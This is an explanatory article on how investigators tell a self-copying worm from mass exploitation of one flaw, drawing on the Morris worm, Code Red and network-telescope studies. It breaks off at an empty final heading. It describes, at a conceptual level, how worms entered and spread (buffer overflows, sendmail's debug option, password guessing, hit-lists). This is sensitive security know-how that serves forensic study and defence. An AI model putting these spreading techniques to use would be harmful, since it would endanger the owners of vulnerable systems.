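# Telling a self-spreading worm from mass exploitation of one flaw, and what the methods offer for failures across AI agents

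## Two explanations for many broken-in machines

A single defect in a widely used program can leave a very large number of computers open to attack at once, and intruders have more than once taken over thousands of them within days. Investigators then have to find out how the break-ins are related. They may be the work of a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next without human help, so that each infected machine goes on to infect more. They may instead be mass exploitation, in which outsiders break into each machine separately through the same defect and the victims play no part in the other break-ins. Computer scientists have worked on telling the two apart since at least 1988, when the Morris worm spread across the early internet. They capture the attacking code, record traffic that arrives at unused addresses, compare the growth of an outbreak with epidemic models,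 and reconstruct which machine infected which. The question has lately come up again with AI agents (language models that act through tools such as mail, files and the web), because many organisations now run numerous copies of the same agent, and a weakness in one copy is probably a weakness in all.

*Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and Brown, reports that one worm infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours on 19 July 2001. The worm exploited a flaw in IIS, Microsoft's web server program. Many separate intruders would also have been a plausible first guess. The security company eEye had published the flaw on 18 June and Microsoft had released a fix on 26 June, so anyone with the skill had had weeks to prepare an attack. The study's instruments recorded attempts to connect to addresses where no computer existed, and such attempts never stop entirely. In the preceding weeks, between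 100 and 600 machines had been sending them in any two-hour period, most likely in search of weaknesses. People on mailing lists correctly suspected a new version of a worm that had appeared a week earlier. According to *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, by Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), a mathematical model then supported the suspicion, but only disassembling the program settled the matter.

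The right defense depends on which explanation is true. Isolating infected machines stops a worm because those machines do the attacking, but it does nothing against outsiders who attack from elsewhere. Repairing the defect ("patching") helps against both, though Moore and colleagues noted that many computers were infected with Code Red while their owners were still installing the patch.

### The basic terms

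A *vulnerability*, or flaw, is a defect in software that lets an outsider make it do what its owner did not intend. The *vulnerability* page in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than a dozen official definitions, some of which also cover weak procedures and hardware. The flaw that Code Red used was a buffer overflow. The server copied part of an incoming request into a stretch of memory too small to hold it, and the excess overwrote memory that controls what the program does next. An *exploit* is the input or program that takes advantage of a flaw, in this case a malformed web request. CISA's *Explore Terms*, a US government glossary, uses the word more broadly, for any technique that breaches a system's security.

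To deliver an exploit over the internet, an attacker needs an address and a port. An internet (IP) address is the number other machines send data to. The older and still common format has four numbers from 0 to 255, such as 10.9.8.7, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses. Machines on one network usually have addresses that begin the same way. A port is a second number that directs the data to a particular program on the receiving machine. Web servers conventionally use port 80, so Code Red sent its requests there. A *scan* or *probe* is a packet (a small unit of data) sent to an address to find out whether a machine there is open to attack. The number of addresses seen can differ from the number of machines, because many internet providers give a customer a new address from time to time. Moore and colleagues concluded that address counts do not accurately measure a worm's spread over periods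 longer than 24 hours.

NIST's guide to malware incidents describes a worm as a self-contained program that replicates itself and usually runs without any action by the user. A virus inserts itself into other files and typically needs somebody to open one. Weaver, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms*, caution that the line between the two is not sharp, but Code Red was clearly a worm. A newly arrived copy started a hundred parallel threads, and 99 of them generated random addresses and sent the exploit to each, with the worm's own code inside the request. A vulnerable server that received the request ran the code and, without any further human action, began doing the same, sending roughly 11 probes a second.

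A *botnet* is a set of infected machines ("bots") that one operator controls. *A Multifaceted Approach to Understanding the Botnet Phenomenon* (Abu Rajab, Zarfoss and colleagues, 2006) treats the command channel as the defining feature. Most botnets at the time used an ordinary chat system, where each bot joined a chat room and carried out the instruction in the room's topic line. A worm may have such a channel but does not need one.

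Finally, a *shared source* is one poisoned item, such as a software update or a web page, that many victims take in separately.

### The rival explanations

Mass exploitation can come from one attacker or many, and the two leave different traces. An investigator therefore has to consider a worm, many independent attackers, one attacker using central servers, a shared source, and combinations of these.

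Independent attackers can strike at the same time without coordinating, because they can all learn of a flaw once it is published. The *2025 Mass Internet Exploitation Report* (2025) from GreyNoise, a company that records scanning traffic across the internet, describes ransomware gangs, botnets and mass scanners exploiting public flaws, sometimes within hours of disclosure. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, counted 146 serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 in 2024, and reports that exploitation usually begins within days of publication. Both firms sell protection against such attacks and rely on their own data, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Still, even without a worm, one should expect a burst of victims in the week after a disclosure, such as the one that followed the React2Shell flaw in late 2025.

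One attacker with a few servers can produce a similar burst. In February 2026, attackers tried to exploit a flaw in Ivanti Endpoint Manager Mobile, which companies use to manage their employees' phones. VPNCentral's *83% of Ivanti EPMM Exploit Attempts Traced to Single IP* reports that GreyNoise recorded 417 exploitation sessions from eight IP addresses in the first nine days of the month, and that 346 of them (83%) came from one address. These were attempts, not successful break-ins. The concentration makes a single operator likely but doesn't prove it, because a hosting company can rent the same machine to several customers.

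Mass exploitation can also be mistaken for a worm. In *Towards Situational Awareness of Large-scale Botnet Probing Events*, Li, Goyal and colleagues study events in which many remote machines probe a network in a coordinated way. In such an event, one person may be using thousands of source addresses, on machines taken over earlier, perhaps through a different flaw. If the new victims do not attack other machines, this is still mass exploitation.

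When the attack comes through a shared source, the victims download the malicious software themselves. Weaver and colleagues explain how this can work through automatic updaters, programs that periodically download, install and run new software. Early updaters did not check where a file came from, so an attacker only had to supply a false one. If an updater does check, the attacker may have to steal the private keys, or secret codes, that the supplier uses to sign genuine updates. The same paper mentions a booby-trapped copy of OpenSSH, a common remote login program, that reached users through mirror sites, which are servers that hold duplicate copies of downloads.

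Real outbreaks often combine these routes. Nimda, which appeared in September 2001, attacked web servers directly, emailed itself in bulk, copied itself into shared network folders, and entered machines through back doors left by earlier worms. It also added exploit code to the pages of the web servers it infected, so each server became a shared source of infection for its visitors. Botnets combine routes too, since their programs often spread like worms and the operator can then send them commands or new code from one central point.

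It may also be that nobody has broken into anything. In *Using Honeynets for Internet Situational Awareness*, Yegneswaran, Barford and Paxson ran a network of 1,280 decoy addresses for six months. More than a thousand machines suddenly began to contact one of those addresses in February 2005, apparently because of a misconfiguration in the file-sharing system eDonkey.

### Why they look alike at first

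All of these explanations require the victims to have something in common. For a worm or an outside attacker, it is the flaw. For a poisoned update, it is usually an updater that accepts false files, or trust in the same supplier. Victims that all run the same version of the same program therefore fit every explanation. Similar damage does too, because independent attackers may download the same published exploit and leave nearly the same marks.

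The number of known victims also rises in every case. A cumulative count cannot fall, and part of its rise comes from detecting machines that were already compromised. Staniford and colleagues point out that an infected machine takes time to reach any particular site, so a small observation post detects infections late and records a distorted curve. Early in an event, an investigator may therefore have little evidence beyond a few dozen machines and a rising count.

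### What each explanation predicts

The explanations separate when one asks more specific questions.

| | Do victims attack others? | Code on the victims | Spacing of the first cases | Growth of the count | Where attacks come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Worm** | Yes, with the same exploit | The same program, including a part that copies it onward | A few cases, then shorter and shorter gaps | S-shaped: slow, then explosive, then flat as targets run out | Earlier victims, from a growing number of addresses |
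| **Many independent attackers** | No | Differs from victim to victim | Scattered, often soon after disclosure | Irregular, with jumps as new attackers join | Many unrelated addresses, few of them victims |
| **One attacker, central servers** | No | The same or nearly so, with no copying part | Fairly even, at the speed of the attacker's scan | Close to a straight line until the targets run out | A few servers, or an older botnet |
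| **Shared source** | No | The same | Bunched after release, or in step with the update schedule | A sudden jump, then flat | No incoming attack; victims fetched the item themselves |
| **Mixture** | Some do | Two or more programs, or one program with several routes | Often a sudden batch, then shortening gaps | A curve with a visible change of pace | Central servers at first, then victims as well |

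Yegneswaran and colleagues drew up similar expectations for worms, botnet sweeps and misconfigurations, and compared them with records of six worm outbreaks, twelve botnet sweeps and four misconfigurations. No single test worked in every case. Combining the tests looked promising, but they could not yet consistently tell the three kinds of event apart, and some of their botnet labels were themselves best guesses. They did not test for independent attackers or a shared source, so the table's entries for those two are inferred from how the attacks work.

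Timing was the hardest evidence to use. The researchers had expected a botnet sweep to begin with a spike, as all the bots acted on an order at once. But the source code of phatbot, a widely used botnet controller, suggested that each bot checked for new instructions every 1,000 seconds, so new attackers would arrive at a steady rate over 10 to 20 minutes. In one sweep, with 26,010 sources, the arrivals stretched over about 10,000 seconds. At a steady rate the gaps between arrivals vary at random around a constant average, whereas a worm's gaps shrink because every new victim adds to the number of attackers. The length of the period over which new sources appeared was not enough to reveal this difference. The shape of the count over time was somewhat more useful, since in the sweep it rose quickly and then ever more slowly, while Code Red's curve bent upwards.

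Even the shape of the growth curve can mislead. The first version of Code Red was a worm, but it grew only in a straight line because a programming error made its copies on different machines attack the same addresses in the same order. A worm's author could also disguise the slow start. Staniford and colleagues described how the first copy might carry a *hit-list*, a prepared list of perhaps 10,000 to 50,000 likely targets, and divide it among its descendants. The opening minutes would then look much like a burst from a central server.

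Whether victims attack others is the most direct question in the table, but a quick check can give the wrong answer. CodeRedII, a separate worm that used the same IIS flaw in August 2001, lay dormant on a new victim for a day and then restarted the machine before it began to spread. An administrator who searched the logs for the hours just before the attacks started would have found nothing unusual. A "yes" does not by itself show that a worm is responsible, since bots also attack others when their operator orders it.

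Comparing code can mislead investigators. CodeRedII contained its own name as a piece of text but was unrelated to Code Red. Slapper, another worm, was the older Scalper with a new exploit. Shared fragments may mean only that one author borrowed from another, so investigators have to compare whole programs and, above all, look for the part that copies the program to other machines.

Attacks from unfamiliar addresses are weak evidence of newly compromised machines. GreyNoise found that 52% of attempts at remote code execution (running one's own commands on somebody else's machine) came from addresses it had never recorded before. A worm's attacks also don't always come evenly from all over the internet. CodeRedII aimed half its probes at addresses that shared the first number of its host's address, and another three-eighths at those that shared the first two. It is more useful to check whether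 the machines at the attacking addresses run the vulnerable software, because in a pure worm outbreak every attacker must earlier have been a victim, apart from the machines on which somebody first released the worm.

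## Capturing the code: how the Morris worm was shown to copy itself

The most direct way to find out whether a program spreads by itself is to get a copy and read it. In November 1988, after the Morris worm began to overload computers across the internet, researchers at several universities did so within about 36 hours. The network then connected about 60,000 machines and mainly served research. Several participants wrote detailed accounts. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) describes the work at MIT, *A Tour of the Worm* (Seeley, 1989) covers Utah and Berkeley, and *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) covers Purdue and collects reports from other sites. Eichin and Rochlis call the program a virus, but "worm" fits better because it did not insert itself into other programs. All times below are Eastern.

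### What administrators saw

On the evening of Wednesday 2 November, administrators noticed their machines slowing down. The list of running programs showed dozens or hundreds of copies of what looked like the shell, the Unix program that runs typed commands. New copies appeared faster than the administrators could kill them, and a rebooted machine was overloaded again within minutes.

Seeley recorded how quickly the worm overloaded the computer science department's central computer at the University of Utah, which it infected at 11:49 p.m. The machine's load average, roughly the number of jobs waiting for the processor, was normally between 0.5 and 2 at that hour. It reached 5 at 12:21 a.m. and 16 at 1:01. At 1:06 the machine hit its limit of 100 runnable processes and became unusable. An administrator, Jeff Forys, killed the worms at 1:20, but the load was 27 by 1:41, and he shut the machine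 down at 1:49. It was evidently running again by 2:21, when the load reached 37 although he was killing worms continuously.

Many people first suspected a local fault. Pascal Chesnais of the MIT Media Lab saw the strange processes after 10 p.m. and took them for "a local runaway program". His group killed them and only later worked out that something was coming in by mail. At Purdue, Spafford found his machines so overloaded at 7:30 on Thursday morning that he could not read his mail, which included a warning about the worm. He blamed a recurring hardware problem and asked for a restart.

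The returning processes suggested that the cause lay outside the machine, but they did not yet show that it was a worm, since an outsider who kept breaking in would have produced them too.

The first public warning went out at 2:28 a.m. on Thursday. Peter Yee of NASA's Ames Research Center, who was working with the staff at Berkeley that night, wrote to a mailing list for network specialists: "We are currently under attack from an Internet VIRUS." He named five affected sites and advised readers to turn off several network services, including mail. At 3:34 a.m. an anonymous message to the same list described three ways to stop the program. One concerned a flaw in the finger service, which answers queries about a machine's users. According to Eichin and Rochlis, only someone told by the worm's author could have known about that flaw so early. The sender was Andy Sudduth of Harvard, whom the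 worm's author had telephoned. His message did almost no good because it was delayed for most of a day by a relay computer that was off the network for most of the crisis.

### A repair that did not hold

Shortly before 6 a.m., Keith Bostic of Berkeley posted a repair for sendmail, the program that handled mail on most Unix machines. He also advised people to rename the compiler, which turns a program's text into something a machine can run, because the worm needed it. Many administrators applied only the sendmail repair. The National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988) records that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tested this repair on one machine, and the worm infected the machine again once it was reconnected to the network. Purdue's staff also found on Thursday afternoon that repaired machines could be reinfected.

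A site that is broken into again after closing the known flaw may be facing the same worm using another flaw, rather than a second intruder. Ron Hoffmann, a network engineer at MIT, found evidence of this at about 6 p.m., when he saw an attempt to log in to a router from a machine that people had thought immune because its mail program did not have the flaw. The worm was running there under the user name "nobody", which only one network service on that machine, finger, used. His colleague Bill Sommerfeld guessed that the finger server read requests into a stretch of memory without checking their length. He wrote a harmless exploit to test the idea, and it worked, making the server send back the word "Bozo!".

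### Catching a copy and reading it

The worm's author had made it hard to catch. A running copy renamed itself after the shell, read its own files into memory and deleted them from the disk. It stopped the system from saving an image of its memory if it crashed. About every three minutes it replaced itself with a new process that had a different process number. It disguised the text inside the program, such as file names and commands, by applying a simple transformation to each character.

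People still found copies because so many machines were infected. At 1:30 p.m. on Thursday, Dan Geer and Jeff Schiller took two versions from machines in MIT's Statistics Center, one for each type of computer the worm could infect. Later that day, Stan Zanarotti and Ted Ts'o obtained a memory image of the worm running on a machine in another MIT laboratory. By 9 p.m., Ts'o had written a program that decoded the worm's disguised text.

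The captured files contained machine instructions, which people can read only slowly. A disassembler lists these instructions one by one in readable form. *Decompiling* reconstructs the program in a language that programmers use, in this case C. To guard against misreadings, the MIT team wanted a C version that would compile back into the captured program. Mark Eichin divided the routines among the group after midnight, and they finished at about 5 a.m. on Friday. They had little more than a disassembler and the computer's manual, though MIT's copy of the Unix source code helped. Berkeley's team, which had begun on Thursday evening, finished at about 9 a.m.

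The two groups worked separately but not wholly independently, since they talked by telephone and exchanged code at 5:45 a.m. Spafford's later analysis, *The Internet Worm Program*, drew on two completely independent decompilations, which is a better safeguard against the mistakes tired people make. At 3:17 a.m., for example, two members of the MIT team wrongly concluded that the worm's password-encryption routine was the standard one from the Unix library.

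### One program with several ways in

The decompiled code showed that the repair had failed because the worm had several ways into a machine. It could infect only Sun-3 workstations and VAX computers running Berkeley's version of Unix or a close relative.

- **Mail.** Sendmail had a debugging option that many suppliers and administrators left on. It let the sender of a message name a command, instead of a person, as the recipient, and the receiving machine then ran the command.
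- **Finger.** The worm sent the finger server 536 bytes, and the server put them in a space meant for 512. This buffer overflow, the kind of flaw that Code Red later used, made the server open a shell for the sender. This worked only on VAX machines.
- **Guessed passwords.** Unix kept encrypted passwords in a file that every user could read. The worm encrypted its own guesses and looked for matches. It tried the user's own name in several forms, then a list of 432 words, then the system's spelling dictionary. Some sites reported that such guessing quickly broke more than half their passwords. The worm then tried the same name and password on other machines where that user had an account.
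- **Trusted logins.** Some machines accepted users from listed partner machines without a password, and the worm used those arrangements as well.

Whichever route succeeded, the worm then sent a 99-line C program, which the victim compiled and ran. This program connected back to the machine that had sent it and fetched the worm's VAX version, its Sun version and a copy of its own 99 lines. The victim tried both versions, and the one that ran had everything it needed to infect another machine in the same way. This part of the code was decisive in telling a worm from an outside attacker, because it showed that each victim received its files from the previous victim, without a central server.

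Mass exploitation typically involves many attackers using one flaw, but the Morris worm was one program that used several. An investigator who grouped the victims by how their machines were entered would have found several groups and might have inferred a separate attacker for each. The MIT group instead feared that the worm had found one unknown flaw common to all network services, after Milo Medin of NASA told them on Thursday that it seemed to attack services at random. But the code contained only the routes described above, plus attempts to open remote-login connections, which the worm used only to test whether a machine was worth attacking.

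### Why the worm overloaded its victims

The worm's author had foreseen that copies would reach machines that were already infected. A new copy tried to contact a fixed port on its own machine, where an earlier copy might be listening. If one answered, the two exchanged numbers to confirm that both were copies of the worm, and one of them, chosen at random, would quit. One copy in seven, also chosen at random, skipped this check.

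Spafford thought this one-in-seven rule was probably the main cause of the overload. One machine in the University of Chicago's physics department logged more than 225 attempts to infect it through finger between midnight and 7:30 a.m. If 225 attempts had each left a copy behind, about 32 copies would have skipped the check.

Eichin and Rochlis put more weight on timing errors. Only one copy could listen at a time. When several arrived on a clean machine within 5 to 20 seconds of each other, one became the listener, and the rest stopped trying to listen and kept running, where no later check could reach them. A copy on a busy machine could also miss the time limit for exchanging the numbers. Each new infection added load because the machine had to compile the new copy, so the check became less reliable as infections accumulated. Even a copy that had lost the draw collected its lists of targets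 and users, tried the obvious passwords, and then tried ten words from its own list before quitting. The resulting load also revealed the worm's presence, and Eichin and Rochlis regard the faulty check as critical to the worm's failure.

### Running the worm in isolation

Reading code shows what a program should do, but its author may have made mistakes, so the MIT team also set out to watch the worm run. By 1 a.m. on Friday they had connected a target workstation, a second workstation that recorded traffic and a personal computer that monitored packets. A filtering device separated this "virus net" from the rest of the network, but not completely, because the workstations needed outside file and name servers. The team judged the remaining risk acceptable. They planned to write the names of other machines in various places on the target to see which ones the worm would find.

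At first the worm would not run because it needed particular arguments, or starting instructions, which the team found only by decompiling more of the code. John Kohl got it running at 3:40 a.m. It soon tried to connect to the mail, finger and remote-login services of every gateway (a machine that joins networks) that the target knew of, and later it tried the password and trusted-login routes on one gateway. The team never saw it attack a randomly chosen address. The code contained routines for that, but the team's reading of the code had already suggested that they did not work.

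### What the code could not prove

Captured code can prove that a program is able to spread, but code alone can mislead about whether it spread from one given machine to another. On Thursday evening Zanarotti and Ts'o found the address of a Berkeley computer called ernie inside the worm, in a routine that seemed to send messages there. Around midnight the team thought they saw packets going to ernie and replies coming back. Tim Shepard, a graduate student, had stored hundreds of megabytes of packet headers (the address labels on network traffic) from a part of MIT's network that had infected machines on Thursday morning. He searched them and found no unusual traffic to ernie. Later analysis of the code showed why. One copy in fifteen was supposed to send a single byte to ernie, but the worm's author had set up the wrong kind of connection, so the byte never left the machine.

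Investigators needed records from the machines themselves to show that the worm had passed between them. The 225 attempts in Chicago's log came from computers at Cornell. Gene Myers of the National Computer Security Center studied Cornell's mail logs and found a test or launch of the worm at 5:01:59 p.m. on Wednesday and an infection of a second Cornell machine at 5:04. Machines at the University of North Carolina began to attack others at about 10:40 p.m., just after the worm had infected them. Records like these match one prediction of the worm explanation, that infected machines go on to attack others.

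Investigators also learned from the code which traces to look for, though a trace can have other causes. The worm's test connections closed so quickly that the receiving machine logged an error, which did not include the other machine's address. The Media Lab's logs showed many such errors from 9:48 p.m. on Wednesday, but also nine scattered ones between 26 October and that afternoon. Eichin and Rochlis could not tell whether those nine were early tests of the worm or ordinary dropped connections, and they assumed the latter.

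Nobody examined every victim, so the claim that one program caused all the cases remained an inference, though a strong one. A defense found at Purdue supported it. Captured copies showed that the worm wrote its program to a file called "sh" in a certain directory. Purdue's staff created a directory named "sh" in the same place, which blocked the worm from writing its file, and confirmed after repeated attempts that this prevented infection. This defense would be unlikely to stop a different intruder, so wherever it worked, it was evidence that the same program was attacking.

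The monitoring centers of the two main networks, ARPANET and MILNET, could not give an overall picture of the worm's spread, which looked to them like routine activity.

Establishing where the worm started was even harder. Myers's logs pointed to Cornell, but Clifford Stoll of Harvard and others believed that the worm had started from a computer at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. System logging on that computer had been broken for two weeks, and its separate login record disappeared on Thursday. When Eichin and Rochlis wrote, nobody had analysed the infected Cornell machines. The published times also contain errors. The National Computer Security Center's chronology puts Yee's warning at 11:28 p.m. Eastern, three hours earlier than the MIT and Utah accounts do, apparently because somebody mistook a Pacific time for an Eastern one. The same mistake may explain why the chronology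 has a machine in Pittsburgh infecting the RAND Corporation in California at 6:30 p.m., while Seeley dates RAND's infection to 9:24.

The code did not name its author, so the evidence against Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, came from other sources. Federal officials told Spafford that they had statements from people Morris had discussed the worm with, records of early versions running on Cornell's computers, and copies of the code from his account.

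### How many machines it infected

The usual figure of 6,000 infected machines began as a guess. On Thursday evening a television crew interviewed Jeff Schiller and James Bruce, MIT's vice president for information systems. They said that the internet had 60,000 computers and estimated that the worm had infected 10% of the 2,000 at MIT. Eichin and Rochlis call that rate "a pure guess". Some reporters explained that the same rate across the whole internet would give 6,000, but others wrote only that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines. The guess is still repeated as fact, as in the title of a 2025 anniversary article from Tom's Hardware, *the Morris worm infected 10% of the Internet within 24 hours*.

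Most other estimates are lower or vaguer. Stoll put the total at about 1,000 by 4 a.m. on Thursday. Spafford put it at less than 5% of the network, or under 3,000 machines. Seeley gives "hundreds or thousands", and GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress, wrote only of thousands. But according to a Stanford report, the worm reached most of the Unix machines on campus, out of some 2,500 computers, which is hard to square with Stoll's total unless many of them were infected later. Nobody counted the infected machines. The evidence supports a figure between one thousand and several thousand, and 6,000 has no better basis than the other estimates.

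### The procedure

An investigator using this method today needs to get a copy from an infected machine quickly. Memory matters as much as the disk, since the Morris worm kept its files only in memory once it was running. If no infected machine is available, a decoy can catch a copy, but it may take a while. The US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory put a specially protected computer on the network at 11 p.m. on Thursday, and it did not catch the worm until 12:30 a.m. on Saturday, when most sites had already cleaned up.

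The next step is to show that the program replicates on machines cut off from the network. Replication there is strong evidence of a worm, but a failure to replicate is only weak evidence against one, because the copy may lack an instruction or a file that it would normally receive from the machine that sent it. The Army laboratory could not reinfect its test machine until Saturday, although the program was certainly a worm. When a copy does not run, the investigator has to look for the copying routine in the code. Disassembly settled the question for Code Red in 2001. If the program is complete and has no such routine, the attack must have come from somewhere other than the victims.

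Finally, the investigator checks that the same code is on unconnected victims, such as machines at different organisations that do not share accounts or trusted logins. Matching code on neighbouring machines is weaker evidence, since one intruder could have moved between them by hand. The investigator should compare the files that the program carries with it, because each victim of the Morris worm combined those files with its own system libraries, so two finished copies of the same worm could differ. Code from an attacker's server is weaker evidence than code from a victim, because one server may hold the tools of several attackers.

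## Watching unused addresses: network telescopes and what they miss

Captured code shows what a program can do, but someone has to find an infected machine first, and one machine gives little idea of how many others are infected. In 1988, the monitoring centers of the main networks could not follow the Morris worm because its traffic looked like ordinary traffic. Researchers later got around this problem by recording traffic sent to unused addresses.

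A *network telescope* is a block of unused internet addresses whose incoming traffic is recorded. The owner announces the block to the internet's routing system, so routers deliver any packet sent there to a recording machine. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact an unused address, so the telescope receives almost none of the ordinary traffic that would hide an attack on a working network. A worm that picks its targets at random does not avoid unused addresses, so some of its probes land in the telescope.

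A telescope also receives packets from misconfigured software and replies from the victims of flooding attacks. An attacker who floods a server often puts random forged source addresses on the packets, and the server replies to those addresses, some of which lie in the telescope. A flood of this kind aimed at the telescope itself would look like many machines scanning it. In their Code Red study, Moore and colleagues therefore counted a machine as infected only if it had sent at least two opening packets to port 80 at unused addresses, since a random forged address is unlikely to appear twice.

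A network telescope records each packet's time, source and destination addresses, and port. Investigators can use the source addresses to see whether the number of attacking machines is growing, as it does with a worm. However, an older botnet that starts scanning for a new flaw also produces thousands of sources.

### How long the first probe takes to arrive

The size of a telescope determines how soon it records an infected machine. Network engineers write the size of an address block as a slash followed by the number of leading bits its addresses share. Addresses in the older internet format are 32-bit numbers, so there are 2^32 of them. A /8 ("slash eight"), such as all the addresses beginning with 10, leaves 24 bits free and so contains 2^24, or about 16.7 million, addresses. A /16 has 65,536 addresses, and a /23 has 512. Adding one to the number after the slash halves the block.

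Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2004), in *Network Telescopes*, derived the expected wait. Suppose that an infected machine sends *r* probes a second and picks each target evenly from all 2^32 addresses. A telescope with *n* addresses then receives any given probe with probability *p* = *n* / 2^32. Each probe is an independent try, like a throw of a die. It takes six throws on average to get a six, and in the same way it takes 1/*p* probes on average to hit the telescope. Dividing by the number of probes per second gives the time:

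expected wait = 1 / (*r* × *p*) = 2^32 / (*n* × *r*) seconds

At Code Red's 11 probes a second, the expected wait for a /8 telescope to receive a probe from an infected host is 2^32 / (2^24 × 11) = 256 / 11, or about 23 seconds. The wait is much longer for smaller telescopes.

| Telescope | Addresses | Expected wait at 11 probes a second | Wait needed to record 95% of such machines |
|---|---|---|---|
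| /8 | 16,777,216 | 23 seconds | 70 seconds |
| /16 | 65,536 | 99 minutes | 5 hours |
| /23 | 512 | 8.8 days | 26 days |
| One address | 1 | 12 years | 37 years |

The last column comes from the chance that at least one probe arrives within *T* seconds, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*rT*). At the expected wait this chance is about 63%, so more than a third of infected machines take longer than that to appear. The chance reaches 95% after about three times the expected wait.

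A faster worm shortens all these times. Machines infected with SQL Slammer, a worm from January 2003, averaged about 4,000 probes a second. At that speed, a probe from a given machine would reach even a /23 in about 35 minutes on average.

A small telescope can still reveal an ongoing outbreak because many machines are probing at once. If all 359,000 machines infected with Code Red had been active together, a /23 would have received a probe about every two seconds, but it would have shown very little about individual machines. According to Moore and colleagues' telescope paper, even a /16 would record fewer than 43% of Code Red's victims in any one hour.

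A machine's first recorded probe shows only the latest time it could have started scanning. If the machine sends 11 probes a second, an investigator monitoring a /8 can be 99% confident that it started less than two minutes before that probe. With a /16, the same confidence requires a window of more than seven and a half hours. The main Code Red outbreak lasted less than 14 hours, so an investigator with only a /16 could not have worked out the order in which the worm infected most of its victims.

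### Telescopes that answer, and decoy machines

Most internet services, including the web, use TCP, a protocol in which two machines set up a connection before they exchange any data. The caller sends an opening packet (a SYN), the other machine answers, and the caller confirms before sending its request. A traditional telescope is *passive*, meaning it never answers, so it records only the opening packet. The exploit travels in the request, which the attacker's machine never sends.

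In August 2001, this limit kept Moore and colleagues from telling machines infected with Code Red from those infected with CodeRedII, an unrelated worm that used the same flaw. Both worms were probing port 80, and the researchers could not distinguish them without the contents of the requests. The limit does not apply to worms that use UDP, a simpler protocol without a set-up phase. The whole of SQL Slammer fitted into one UDP packet, so a passive telescope that stored complete packets recorded the entire worm.

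An *active* telescope answers the opening packets sent to addresses that have no machine behind them. *Internet-Scale Measurement of React2Shell Exploitation Using an Active Network Telescope* (Singh, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 511 addresses in India and another with 124 at a different location. Once answered, the caller sends the first part of its request, as it would to a real server. The telescope stores everything that arrives within five seconds, so the researchers can read the exploit itself, as they did with the attacks on the React2Shell flaw in December 2025.

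Answering also rules out forged sources. The answer goes to the address the caller claimed and contains a number the caller must use in its next packet. A forger at another address normally never receives that number, so it cannot complete the connection. This matters in a worm investigation because the argument that victims are attacking others depends on the source addresses being genuine.

Active telescopes need more equipment than passive ones because they answer scanners, so they tend to be small. By the formula above, a telescope of 511 addresses would take almost nine days to detect a machine scanning at Code Red's speed. *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation* (Kempen, Mok and colleagues, 2026) points out that answering can also change what scanners do next, which makes the results hard to compare with those of passive telescopes.

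A *honeypot* is a decoy machine that runs or imitates a vulnerable service and keeps responding after the first request. An active telescope may capture an exploit that only instructs the victim to download a program from elsewhere. A honeypot can follow that instruction and download the program, which investigators can then analyze. If the honeypot runs real vulnerable software, they can also observe whether it starts probing other addresses, provided they keep those probes from reaching other people's machines.

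Decoys cover fewer addresses than a telescope, because nobody can run 16.7 million convincing ones. Moore and colleagues, in the telescope paper, discuss combining the two in a "honeyfarm", where decoys answer for a selection of a telescope's addresses. The operator then has to decide which packets to answer, and the answers add traffic when an outbreak may already have congested the network. A large passive telescope is still the best choice for counting scanning machines.

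### What distorts the record

The formula assumes that an infected machine picks its targets evenly. CodeRedII did so for only one probe in eight. It aimed the rest at its host's own /8 or /16, on the theory that neighbouring machines often run the same software.

The effect depends on where the telescope is. Take a /16 telescope and a CodeRedII machine that sends 11 probes a second. If the machine is in a different /8, only its random probes can reach the telescope, and the expected wait rises from 99 minutes to about 13 hours. If the machine is in the same /8 but a different /16, half of its probes are spread over that /8, and the wait falls to about 47 seconds. Two telescopes of the same size could therefore record very different numbers of probes from the same worm. Arbor Networks, a security company, measured three CodeRedII probes for every Code Red probe in 2001, but the Code Red researchers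 expected this ratio to vary widely from place to place.

The Code Red researchers had one of the largest telescopes in the world, covering most of a /8. That /8 contained no vulnerable machines, so the telescope received only CodeRedII's random probes. CodeRedII spread widely in August 2001, but the researchers saw no change in the overall rate of probes when it began. It ran three to six times as many scanning threads as Code Red but sent only one probe in eight to random addresses, so the extra threads did not add to what the telescope received. The number of sources did not rise either, because CodeRedII infected the same kinds of machine as Code Red.

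CodeRedII also lay dormant for a day on each machine it infected. This misled administrators reading their logs, and it would have made each infection appear at least a day late in telescope data, because a telescope detects a machine only when it starts to probe. An investigator can correct for a fixed delay like this, but only after learning of it from the code.

Address counts can overstate the number of infected machines, because a machine that keeps probing after its provider gives it a new address looks like a new victim. Moore and colleagues recorded Code Red probes from about two million addresses between 2 and 16 August 2001, but no more than 143,000 were active in any ten-minute period.

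To find out whether changing addresses could explain the gap, they took small blocks of neighbouring addresses and compared the total number that had ever sent probes with the largest number active in any two hours. In some blocks the two numbers were equal, as expected if every machine kept its address, but in many others the total was up to fifteen times as large. Based on this comparison, they warned against counting addresses over more than 24 hours.

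The figure of 143,000 is not the true total either. The number of active machines rose at about 8 a.m. local time and fell in the evening as people switched off their office computers, so some infected machines were missing from the count at any moment. Machines behind the same home or office router can also share one public address, which makes a count of addresses too low.

A telescope may also fail when it is most needed. At 16:30 UTC on 19 July 2001, a router on the researchers' campus began blocking outside traffic to the telescope to relieve congestion caused by Code Red. New infections peaked at about 2,000 a minute around the same time. The researchers had to switch to sampled records from the router, and a half-hour gap in those records later produced a false spike of 7,700 new victims in one minute. The telescope that recorded the Witty worm in 2004 was overloaded too.

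A telescope also misses attacks aimed only at known targets. An outsider with a list of vulnerable servers has no reason to contact an empty address, and neither does a worm that finds its victims without scanning at random. The Morris worm took its targets mainly from files and network tables on the machines it had infected, so a telescope would probably have recorded almost nothing in 1988. If there are many victims and the telescope is quiet, an investigator can rule out a worm that scans at random across the whole internet, but not a shared source, a careful outside attacker or a worm with a hit-list.

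### Telescopes in 2025 and 2026

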